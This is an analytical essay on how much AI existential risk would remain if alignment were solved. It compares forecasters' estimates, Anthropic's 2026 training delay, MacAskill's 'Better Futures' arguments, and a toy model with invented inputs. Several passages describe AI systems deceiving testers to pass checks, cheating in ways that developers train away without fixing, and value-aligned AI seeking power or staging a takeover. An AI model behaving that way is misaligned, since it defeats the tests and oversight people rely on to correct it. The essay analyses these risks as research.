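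In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt described how an effort could fail even if the first systems to take over safety research were well aligned. These systems might be thoughtful and try hard, but report that they can't align their more capable successors in the time available. He expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and thinks the field could then make four or five years of progress in one year. The early systems would count as aligned under Christiano's definition, but the solution wouldn't carry over to their successors. They would need somebody to slow development down, which is possible under Plan A but probably beyond the power of the small team in Plan D.

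He could also imagine the process going well. If the systems that first take over the research are reliable enough, each generation could make the next one better aligned. A forecaster who assumes a durable solution assumes that this happens. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly capabilities grow in the meantime.

### Could research cut the risk from 50% to 5%?

Plan A's takeover risk is about a tenth of Plan E's. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, a 2025 post about delegating alignment research to AI, guessed at a reduction of almost the same size. Takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5%, by this guess, if people did a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research very well and at the right time. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, because the other person in the discussion had begun by describing a disagreement with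 him and later called this disagreement "the third crux".

The proposed research would aim to prevent "egregious misalignment", in which AI deliberately misleads its testers or does obviously unintended and dangerous things, and to solve other problems that block a handover. It would not require a deep theory of intelligence, and much of it would become easier once powerful AI existed to experiment on. The commenter didn't think a billion dollars would be enough by itself, because the work is hard to check and hard to expand.

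The sceptic replied that a 90% reduction "can't be right", because the measures would tend to work or fail together. Developers would also make mistakes in controlling the AI systems they used for the experiments, which would add to the risk.

To illustrate the first point, suppose developers have four measures, each with a 50% chance of stopping a takeover that would otherwise happen. If the measures fail independently, all four fail one time in sixteen, and a 50% risk of takeover falls to about 3%. If they always fail together, the risk falls only to 25%. They might fail together because an AI system that can get past one test by deception can probably get past others the same way, and any research that relied on those tests would then be wrong too.

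Cutting the risk of takeover from 50% to 5% requires the measures together to prevent at least nine in ten of the takeovers that would otherwise happen. Shared weaknesses make this harder but not impossible, since a weakness might rarely matter. The sceptic's "can't" is therefore too strong, but the objection is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of separate measures. The first commenter agreed that the size of the reduction was unclear and called 50% to 5% a best guess.

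The post proposes a way to get useful research from AI even if humans can't judge that research directly. Developers would train AI on questions about which the graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and reward it for how it weighs evidence. They would then test whether it could make superhuman forecasts or rediscover findings they kept out of its training data. If it passed, they would defer to its advice. According to the post, this works only if the AI isn't egregiously misaligned at the start and doesn't become so as its research gets harder.

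One critic replied that such training would produce work that looks careful, and that checking whether it is careful takes time and expertise. If so, the reduction in risk depends on how long developers are willing to wait. An international project with ten years could check a great deal of research, while a company with a two-month lead would have to trust most of it without checking. The critic also expected "pure chaos" if early AGI systems ran all these experiments. That would make it hard to do the excellent work that the 5% estimate requires.

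### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company, one of the leading AI developers, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of a model's training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

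Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Customers can still use all of its current models.

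Six weeks is short compared with Greenblatt's plans. It is about 70% of the shortest delay in Plan C, while Plan B would take nearly nine times as long at minimum and Plan A almost 90 times as long (all derived). But a group of more than 100 people is much larger than the small team in Plan D. Anthropic's effort therefore seems to fall between Plans C and D. The comparison is rough, because Plan C uses the company's lead to prepare a handover to AI, whereas Anthropic delayed the training of one model and could delay others later.

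Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Plan C requires two to nine months, which might be more time than the leader has.

Amodei also wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Such a short lead makes Plan B harder too. Even if every US company stopped at the same time, Chinese developers would usually catch up within a year, but Plan B requires at least a year. To gain two or three years, the US government would have to increase the lead first, slow Chinese development or reach an agreement with China, which would be a step towards Plan A.

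Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a company will give up something for safety without a disaster to force it, but much weaker evidence that companies would adopt a finished solution. Anthropic had no finished solution and delayed to improve its methods. It is also an unusually willing company, whose chief executive had already called for slower AI development in September, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Gangwar reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well, and asks whether any will. The danger from incomplete adoption comes mainly from the developers least willing to wait, and Anthropic's voluntary delay is little evidence of how they will behave.

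Developers might also put effort into a fix that doesn't work. Greenblatt described to Patel a race in which the United States and China both know their AI systems still cheat in ways that nobody has properly fixed. Incidents become rarer but more severe, and both countries carry on because the situation seems manageable and neither wants to fall behind. He also described a version in which developers train away the incidents they notice and wrongly believe they have solved the underlying problem. Every developer might then adopt the fix with little effort and still face a takeover by a later system. Greenblatt thinks AI companies currently disclose too little about how they train their models for outsiders to tell such a fix from a real solution.

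## Estimates of how much value survives when humans keep control

The estimates so far concern the chance that something goes badly wrong. Some authors instead ask what share of the best achievable value the future would contain if nothing went badly wrong. Suppose that people solve alignment, nobody stages a coup or starts a war, and everyone lives in comfort for as long as they like. If that future contains only a tenth of the value it could have had, 90% of the attainable value is lost even though there was no disaster.

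The loss can be this large because the scale covers everything people might eventually do with other stars and galaxies. A civilisation that turned Earth into a paradise and never left it would waste nearly all of those resources, at least on moral views that hold that more good lives are always better.

A share of value can't replace a probability, because very different prospects can have the same expected value. A future that is certain to reach 10% of its potential has the same expected value as a 90% chance of extinction combined with a 10% chance of perfection. Most people would much prefer the first because they would survive.

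The residual risk in the first example is not obviously zero, either. An existential catastrophe can be defined as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a comfortable future that stays at 10% forever arguably counts as one. By that definition, the residual risk is 100%. One respondent to Bensinger's survey had trouble with the same ambiguity.

### Surviving and Flourishing

In August 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on whether to work on humanity's survival or on the quality of the future if humanity survives. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do avoid one ("Flourishing").

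In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that the chance of Surviving is 80% and that Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Every surviving future is the best feasible one | 80% | 100% | 80% |

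Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as making survival certain.

MacAskill's own estimate of Flourishing is slightly lower than the one in the illustration. He had put it below 1% in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, reports that some of its arguments moved him close to 10% and that further analysis brought him down to 5–10%. For survival he cites other people's figures, including Toby Ord's 16% for total existential risk this century, which would put Surviving at 84%.

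MacAskill warns that the argument fails for anyone with a very high p(doom). In this model, the value lost in surviving futures exceeds the value lost to catastrophe whenever Surviving is greater than Flourishing. If Flourishing is 10%, the first loss is nine times the second when Surviving is 50%, and still 1.6 times the second at Critch's 15% chance of survival (all derived). The argument therefore holds at a higher p(doom) than the warning suggests, provided that Flourishing is that low.

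The two numbers don't correspond to the categories in the earlier estimates. MacAskill counts extinction as a failure to survive, along with permanent disempowerment by a superintelligence that creates nothing of value. A human dictatorship counts as a failure to survive only if it leaves the future nearly worthless. Otherwise it lowers Flourishing, and his examples of work on Flourishing include preventing AI-enabled coups. Subtracting the 31% remaining risk derived from Christiano's figures and multiplying the other 69% by MacAskill's 5% to 10% would therefore count some dictatorships twice.

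### Why a nearly good future might be worth so little

*No Easy Eutopia*, another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the attainable value. Past societies practised slavery without seeing it as a serious wrong, and a future society could make a comparable mistake about digital minds, how many people to create, or what makes a life go well. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes a further argument that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, in which case ten factors at 90% of their best level would give only 35% of the best possible value.

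The effect is stronger if one factor goes badly wrong. The table compares the product of ten factors with their average, which would measure the future's value if the factors added up. All the figures except the 35% are derived.

| Ten factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 50% | 19% | 86% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 4% | 82% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication by pointing out that one problem, such as chronic pain, can spoil an otherwise good life. This argument is persuasive for a single life but less so for a civilisation spread over many galaxies. If one society treats its digital minds badly and another treats them well, the first doesn't reduce the good done in the second, so adding seems more natural than multiplying.

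The result also depends heavily on the number of factors. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, Brobin points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the best future's value. About 440 factors at 90% each would produce that figure (derived). Nobody knows how many separate factors there are, or whether two listed factors are really one, so the model is more useful for explaining how a large loss could arise than for estimating its size.

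Brobin's main objection is that a product of factors between zero and one can never be negative, whereas a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the universe, or punished wrongdoers without limit, might be worse than nothing. In that case, work that made humanity more powerful could do harm.

The factors may also rise and fall together. Suppose that in half of all futures people reason well and get all ten factors right, while in the other half every factor reaches only 80%. Each factor still averages 90%, but the expected product is 55% instead of 35% (calculated from invented inputs). A shared cause of success would therefore raise the future's expected value considerably, and good moral reasoning is an obvious candidate.

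### Greenblatt's 10% to 20%

Greenblatt's estimate of lost value is separate from his 50% chance of catastrophe. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss how good the other half of futures would be, and Greenblatt guesses that one kind of future would achieve 10% to 20% of the attainable value. He sets out its conditions:

- Humans stay in control.
- People have dealt with the risks from misalignment, or those risks turned out not to be a problem.
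- People remain basically sane.
- The world is broadly democratic, with at least the vast majority of cosmic resources under countries about as democratic as France is now.
- Alignment is good enough that human control doesn't slowly decay.

People in this future may still choose to hand decisions to AI successors.

Few estimates of the risk that remains after alignment succeeds are this explicit. Christiano and Robins don't specify whom the AI serves. Greenblatt's list covers durability and rules out the dictatorships and collective madness that account for much of Christiano's remaining risk. Even if all of these conditions are met, Greenblatt expects people to miss 80% to 90% of the value they could have achieved.

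On his scale, zero is a universe run by an AI that maximises something he doesn't care about, and anything worse scores below zero. The top is the outcome he would choose after thinking very hard and deferring to whatever body he considered most reasonable. The 10% to 20% therefore reflects his own values, and someone with different values could score the same future very differently.

Greenblatt attributes much of the loss to people not trying very hard to work out what to do with cosmic resources, and a smaller part to disagreements that would persist even after people had become much better at reasoning and making decisions. Trade between groups with different aims might recover some of the value. But he has already allowed for part of this effect, because he thinks the universe at the bottom of his scale would also benefit from some "acausal" trade, in which parties who can't communicate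 cooperate by predicting what the other would do.

Multiplying the 10% to 20% by his 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives an expected value of 5% to 10% (derived). This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that catastrophes are worth nothing and that every other future meets his conditions. Some of the futures he counts as avoiding catastrophe don't meet them, such as those in which a few people gain enormous power but use it reasonably.

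Risky choices can look attractive when an ordinary success captures little of the attainable value. Greenblatt compares two options. The first has a 5% chance of takeover and achieves 10% of the attainable value if there is no takeover. The second has an 80% chance of takeover and achieves 50% if there is none. Their expected values are 9.5% and 10% (derived), so the second is slightly better even though AI probably takes over. Greenblatt thinks choosing it would be a terrible trade. But he says that for someone choosing between two small projects, a 5% improvement in futures without takeover could easily be worth more than cutting the risk of takeover by 0.1%. He worries, though, that people would cooperate less if everybody chose that way.

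Shlegeris grew up expecting that if AI didn't kill everyone, people would realise nearly all the attainable value and nothing very depressing would remain. He now expects neither. He thinks many countries will get much of what they want from the future unless a war disempowers some of them, and he doesn't feel good about what they want. For example, people on Earth might keep factory farming while others settle the stars, which he would find depressing even though the loss would be tiny on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt replied that 10% of an enormous amount is a lot of good, and that the future could be far worse.

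### How the meaning of "aligned" changes the loss

Greenblatt had heard that Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn of extinction, are much more hopeful than he is about futures in which people avoid an AI takeover. He understood them to expect that people would realise most of the attainable value in those futures, but said he might be wrong.

If Greenblatt is right, part of the disagreement may be about what avoiding a takeover involves. Someone who has value alignment in mind has already assumed away most of this loss, because such AI would do the reflecting that Greenblatt expects people to neglect and then act on the results. Intent alignment prevents none of the loss, since an obedient AI would help an owner who wanted to use a thousand galaxies to glorify himself.

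Value alignment wouldn't necessarily remove the whole loss, though. Suppose a future with obedient AI achieves 15% of the attainable value. Suppose also that 60 of the missing 85 percentage points come from a lack of reflection and 25 from lasting disagreement (an invented split). AI that pursued people's reflective values would recover the 60 points but not the other 25, because people would still want different things. The whole loss would vanish only for a person whose reflective values the AI pursued.

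Obedient AI could also offer moral advice, but this might not change what most people do with their share of the universe. Although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent systems to reason about ethics better than any human, people may not ask for advice, or may ask only for advice that takes their religion or politics for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Others may ignore the answer. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer give your partner's interests special weight, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present.

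### Could people find the narrow target anyway?

Even if the best future is a narrow target, people who aim for it with superintelligent help might reach it. Forethought gives the example of powered flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for the ones that do. If most people with power came to hold the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, meaning one with most of the attainable value. Surprisingly many readers of the essay's drafts believed this. On their view, a permanent dictatorship could be a fairly safe outcome and wouldn't automatically count as residual risk.

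MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that views will converge so widely. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who value pleasure and people who value getting what they want may want very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, which may be why their views are still fairly close, and much more reflection may take those views very far apart.

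Wealth could help, because people tire of luxuries sooner than they run out of good causes. If their wealth grew a billionfold, people with even a weak wish to do good might spend most of it on good causes. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

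The essay reaches a similar conclusion from theories about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably seem strange to most people, and they might refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best.

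Brobin objects that all of this assumes, without argument, that people discover moral truth through reflection. If they instead perceive it through some moral sense that AI lacks, AI advice could lead them further from it. Relying less on AI advice might then be better, but getting people to agree would be no easier.

The paper describes compromise as a more likely route. If most people want a pleasant, recognisable utopia while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get nearly all the value attainable by its own standard, so the two shares would add up to almost 200% (derived). Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily, and binding contracts could enforce them.

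Brobin thinks moral trade matters only in a rather special case, where some but not all people hold the correct view and those people have significant power. The case may be broader, since Forethought would count as few as one person in a million as "some". If a small group wants something that requires almost no sacrifice from everybody else, such as better treatment of digital minds, it may not need much power to get it through trade.

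Trade helps less when several groups each want as much of the universe as possible for different purposes. Forethought guesses that altruists' share of the people with such open-ended wants will be roughly ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would still be only one in a hundred of the people with open-ended wants. Even if all of these altruists held the correct view, and everyone with open-ended wants had equal resources, the altruists would control about 1% of those resources (derived). With little to gain from trade, they might realise only about that share of the attainable value.

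A concentration of power would make trade harder. If one person in a thousand held the correct view, a randomly chosen group of 25 rulers would include such a person only about 2.5% of the time (derived), and people who seize power are not a random sample. A coup could therefore lose most of the attainable value even if it was bloodless and left everyone well fed.

Trade also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses even if he gives in, because she spends the resources on things he doesn't value. Researchers have published little about threats because learning about them can sometimes make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied threats in depth, but they think that carrying out even a few could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

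### The answer depends on what is valuable

Whether compromise leads to a mostly great future depends on which theory of value is correct. Some theories set an upper limit on value, so that beyond a certain point more happy people or beautiful places add nothing, while others set no limit. Theories also differ on how heavily bad things weigh and whether good things can make up for them. The table gives Forethought's conclusions for a world where people trade and some aim at the good.

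| Theory of value | A small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats | People prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; goods can offset bads, which don't weigh very heavily | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| Upper limit; goods can offset bads, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Upper limit; goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | More hopeful |
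| No upper limit | Uncertain if bads don't weigh heavily, otherwise unlikely | Still unlikely, unless other groups' aims happen to fit well with this theory |

Suppose people use 10% of the reachable universe exactly as some theory recommends and put the rest to harmless uses that the theory ignores. If value grows in proportion to resources, the future achieves 10% of its potential. If value reaches its limit once people have used 1% of the universe well, the same future achieves 100% (derived). Two people could therefore agree about everything that happens in that future, including how well AI obeys its operators, and still disagree about whether it falls 90% short of its potential.

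The weight given to suffering could lower the figure just as much. Greenblatt estimates that about 0.5% of all the resources anyone ends up using, in this universe and others, goes to "optimized suffering". That estimate isn't specific to his democratic future. But suppose the same share applied there, his 10% to 20% didn't already allow for it, and each unit of resources spent on suffering did 20 times as much harm as the best use of a unit does good (an invented weight). The suffering would then cancel 10 percentage points of value, lowering his range to between zero and 10% (derived).

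MacAskill and Moorhouse are highly uncertain which theory is correct. They suggest preventing threats even if this requires some sacrifice, because most of the theories they consider are sensitive to threats. They also want a small share of cosmic resources to go to moral views that put an upper limit on value. People could come close to satisfying many of these views at once and still have almost the whole universe left over.

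## How far the remaining risk moves when one condition changes

Estimates of the risk that remains after alignment is solved range from zero to about 77%, partly because forecasters mean different things by "solved". To see how much of the spread this could explain, we can compare the estimates and then change one condition at a time in a simple model.

### What each figure assumes

*AI Survival Stories* isn't the only model in which aligned AI leaves no risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this formula for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

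p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that somebody builds transformative AI, and p₂ is the chance that such AI takes over. p₃ and p₄ cover the ways a takeover can be fatal, through AI that isn't well aligned or AI that isn't corrigible (open to correction). If both are zero, p(doom) is zero. The paper treats a takeover by well-aligned, corrigible AI as the best outcome, a "cornucopia". It also counts every future without a takeover as benign, so a coup by people using obedient AI adds nothing to p(doom).

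In the table, a condition is "stated" if the author gives it, "implied" if it follows from the argument or from the arithmetic behind a derived figure, and "silent" otherwise. These labels describe only the estimate, not everything its author has written. Outcomes and horizons are stated unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Aligned to what | Cost | Adoption | Durability | Remaining risk |
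|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Near future | Owner's intent (implied) | Low (implied) | Wide (implied) | Lasting (implied) | About 8% (derived) |
| Robins | Doom | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | 20% (stated) |
| Greenblatt | Massive loss of value | Silent | Silent | Silent | Full (implied) | Lasting (implied) | 23–34% (derived) |
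| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | Ten years after powerful AI | Silent | Silent | Full (implied) | Lasting for 31%, human-built systems only for 36% (implied) | 31–36% (derived) |
| Critch | Extinction | About 2050 | Owner's orders (implied) | Silent | Silent | Silent | 77% (derived) |
| *AI Survival Stories* | Destruction of humanity | Thousands of years | No goal of destroying humanity (stated) | Silent | Every powerful system (implied) | Thousands of years (stated) | Zero by definition |
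| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Chosen by the user | Corrigible AI (stated) | Silent | The AI that takes over (implied) | Silent | Zero by definition |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | No forecast | No forecast | No unintended power-seeking (stated) | Low enough to give access to the benefits (stated) | One developer (stated) | Limited (stated) | None given |

Cost is the condition most often left out: six of the seven estimates that give a figure neither state nor imply what the alignment method would cost. This matters because none of the seven states how widely the method would be adopted. If everybody used it, an expensive method could prevent as many takeovers as a free one. Five of the estimates imply a level of adoption, but for Greenblatt and Christiano full adoption follows only from the arithmetic, and no one has argued that it is likely.

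Three of the seven sources don't specify whom or what the AI serves, and three don't cover durability. Carlsmith states all four conditions but gives no probability, while Robins gives a probability without stating all four.

The remaining risk is undefined for forecasters who think alignment is unsolvable. They give a solution zero probability, so calculating the risk that remains after one would mean dividing by zero. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a list of total risk estimates, includes a group of people who hold this view.

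### A model with three invented numbers

None of these authors publishes the numbers needed to vary one condition at a time. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, shares a diagram that turns Christiano's list into a sequence of events, but says its specific flows are probably guesses. The model below therefore uses invented inputs:

residual risk = h + (1 − h) × u × m

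- h is the risk from human causes when every powerful system is intent-aligned.
- u is the chance that a developer able to build dangerous AI doesn't use the solution.
- m is the chance that this leads to a takeover.

The factor (1 − h) prevents double counting, since a future that people have already ruined can't be ruined again. With m at 50%, the model gives these results, all derived from invented inputs:

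| Chance that a dangerous developer doesn't use the solution | Intent alignment (h = 10%) | Value alignment (h = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (full adoption) | 10% | 3% |
| 5% (cheap solution) | About 12% | About 5% |
| 30% | 23.5% | About 17.6% |
| 60% (costly solution) | 37% | About 32% |

Under intent alignment, the remaining risk triples if the solution is costly rather than cheap, even though people are no more inclined to start wars or stage coups. Each 10-percentage-point increase in u adds 4.5 percentage points to the remaining risk. Once u exceeds about 22%, rogue developers contribute more to the total than human causes do.

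High adoption doesn't guarantee a low u, because one exception may be enough. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of using the solution, independently of the others. With three developers, u is about 14% and the remaining risk is 16%. With ten, u is 40% and the remaining risk is 28%. So a forecaster who assumes "95% adoption" must also say how many developers there are.

Agreement that a solution is needed may not be enough to get everyone to use it. Krueger compares AI with climate change, which governments haven't brought under control even though scientists have agreed about it for roughly 40 years. He adds that AI safety doesn't even have a scientific consensus yet.

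### What value alignment changes

The size of h depends on which disasters need a willing AI. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Intent alignment deals with the AI's intentions, but the other four routes remain, and h also has to include dictatorships that leave people alive.

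Suppose that 7 of the 10 percentage points in h come from deliberate acts and 3 from unintended disasters. If value-aligned AI refused to take part in any of the deliberate acts but did nothing to prevent the unintended disasters, h would fall to 3%. At full adoption, this would remove 70% of the remaining risk. At u = 60%, it would remove only about 13%, because most of the risk then comes from systems without the solution. At u = 30%, reducing u to about 17% would lower the risk as much as changing the alignment target would.

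The comparison assumes that developers would adopt both kinds of alignment equally often, which is doubtful because a would-be dictator has a reason to adopt intent alignment but not value alignment. If the people behind the 7 points chose obedient AI instead, h would return to 10% and the remaining risk at u = 30% would return to 23.5%. Value alignment would then have improved the careful developers' systems without reducing the risk from the people most likely to abuse AI.

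Value alignment might also be easier to achieve, or more dangerous. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt says some people, especially at Anthropic, think it is easier to train a model to pursue a general idea of virtue than to represent its user faithfully. If they are right, more developers might adopt value alignment, which would lower u. Greenblatt is sceptical and doesn't think anyone has tested the claim properly.

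His larger worry is that long-run values give AI a reason to seek power, because it may think power would let it bring about better results. Anthropic forbids Claude to seize control, but he can imagine the values taking hold more deeply than the prohibition, particularly since "takeover" is hard to define precisely. In the model, if attempts at value alignment created a separate chance of about 7% of a disastrous takeover, that would cancel the whole benefit of cutting h from 10% to 3%.

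### What the model leaves out

Multiplying u by m is simple, but it treats a start-up that skips a safety step and an army that removes the step on purpose as the same kind of event. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, warns of the limitations of "linear" models of risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access would hide important differences between mechanisms.

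The next table shows how some omissions could change the 23.5% result for intent alignment at u = 30%. The results are again calculated from invented inputs.

| What the model leaves out | Changed inputs | Remaining risk | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition makes both conflict and carelessness more likely | h = 20%, u = 60% | 44% | Up |
| Aligned systems help defend against unaligned ones | m = 20% | About 15% | Down |
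| The solution may fail on later systems | A separate 20% chance of failure, with m = 50% | About 31% | Up |
| People gradually lose power without any single disaster | h = 15% | About 28% | Up |

Competition can raise h and u together, because rival states that fear losing a race may both skip safety work and be more willing to attack one another. Raising only u to represent a fiercer race gives a risk of 37%, instead of the 44% from raising both.

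However, a forecaster who already has the right averages should make a small correction the other way. Suppose half of all worlds are calm, with h at 5% and u at 10%, and the other half are racing, with h at 15% and u at 50%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but the remaining risk is 23.0% rather than 23.5%. It is lower because more of the dangers fall in the same worlds, and a world that would be ruined in more than one way counts only once.

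Defence by aligned systems is the most hopeful factor that the calculation omits. If most developers have aligned systems, those systems could find security flaws, watch for rogue AI and help governments respond, which would lower m. The benefit would be larger for a costly solution. Cutting m from 50% to 20% lowers the remaining risk from 37% to about 21% at u = 60%, but only from about 12% to 11% at u = 5%. However, a costly solution would also leave fewer aligned systems for defence, so m might fall less in that case.

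Some defences would raise h. For example, a single, tightly guarded project could also help its leader seize power. If such a project cut u from 30% to 5% but doubled h from 10% to 20%, the remaining risk would be 22%, only slightly lower than before. If h rose above about 21.5%, the remaining risk would be higher than before.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified AI-related catastrophe and outcomes that don't, and gives gradual permanent disempowerment as a possible example of the second kind. Under intent alignment, gradual disempowerment belongs in h, but a forecaster who thinks of h as the risk of war and coups would leave it out.

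### Why the authors would still disagree

Conditions alone can't account for a spread from 8% to 77%. With h at 10% and m at 50%, the remaining risk is only 55% even if some dangerous developer is certain to ignore the solution. For the risk to reach 77% in that case, h would have to be 54%, and with full adoption it would have to be 77%. A remaining risk of 8% requires h to be no higher than 8%, regardless of adoption. These values of h differ largely because people disagree about what humans will do with AI that obeys them.

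Estimates with the same number can also refer to different outcomes. Critch gives a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of an early AGI, while Greenblatt gives a 35% chance of misaligned takeover with no time limit. In a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Shlegeris puts takeover within ten years at about 35%. According to a passage quoted in the same discussion, Greenblatt thinks a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within the following 300 years. His 35% chance of takeover implies about a 9% chance of extinction by that route (derived), roughly a quarter of Critch's figure.

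The choice of outcome can also change h, even if a forecaster's expectations about what people will do stay the same. In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris says that terrible choices about how to use the future may affect how good it is about as much as AI takeover would. Such choices would add nothing to h if only extinction counted, but could account for most of it if a drastic loss of potential also counted.

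A longer horizon raises the total risk from any danger that persists. If h were 10% in each decade, it would reach 41% over five decades (derived). It would rise much less if most of the danger came in the first few years of powerful AI. Comparing Christiano's ten-year figures with Critch's forecast to about 2050 therefore requires a view about when people are most likely to misuse AI.

Differences in outcome and time horizon don't explain the gap between these two estimates. Christiano's 2023 figures imply about a 12% chance that most humans die if no takeover happens. Critch's 77% is more than six times as high, and it is the chance that everyone dies. His forecast leaves about two decades for a slow extinction, compared with Christiano's ten years, because in 2024 he gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. But Christiano's broader category includes futures that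 people have irreversibly ruined within ten years, even if the deaths come later, and its probability is still only 31%. Christiano and Critch disagree about whether owners and governments would let an economy that no longer needs people destroy what people need to live.

Answers to the February 2026 survey of Summit attendees varied widely, even though everyone answered the same question about the same period. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Different ideas of disempowerment explain some of this spread, but different expectations about when AGI will arrive seem to explain little. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation (derived).
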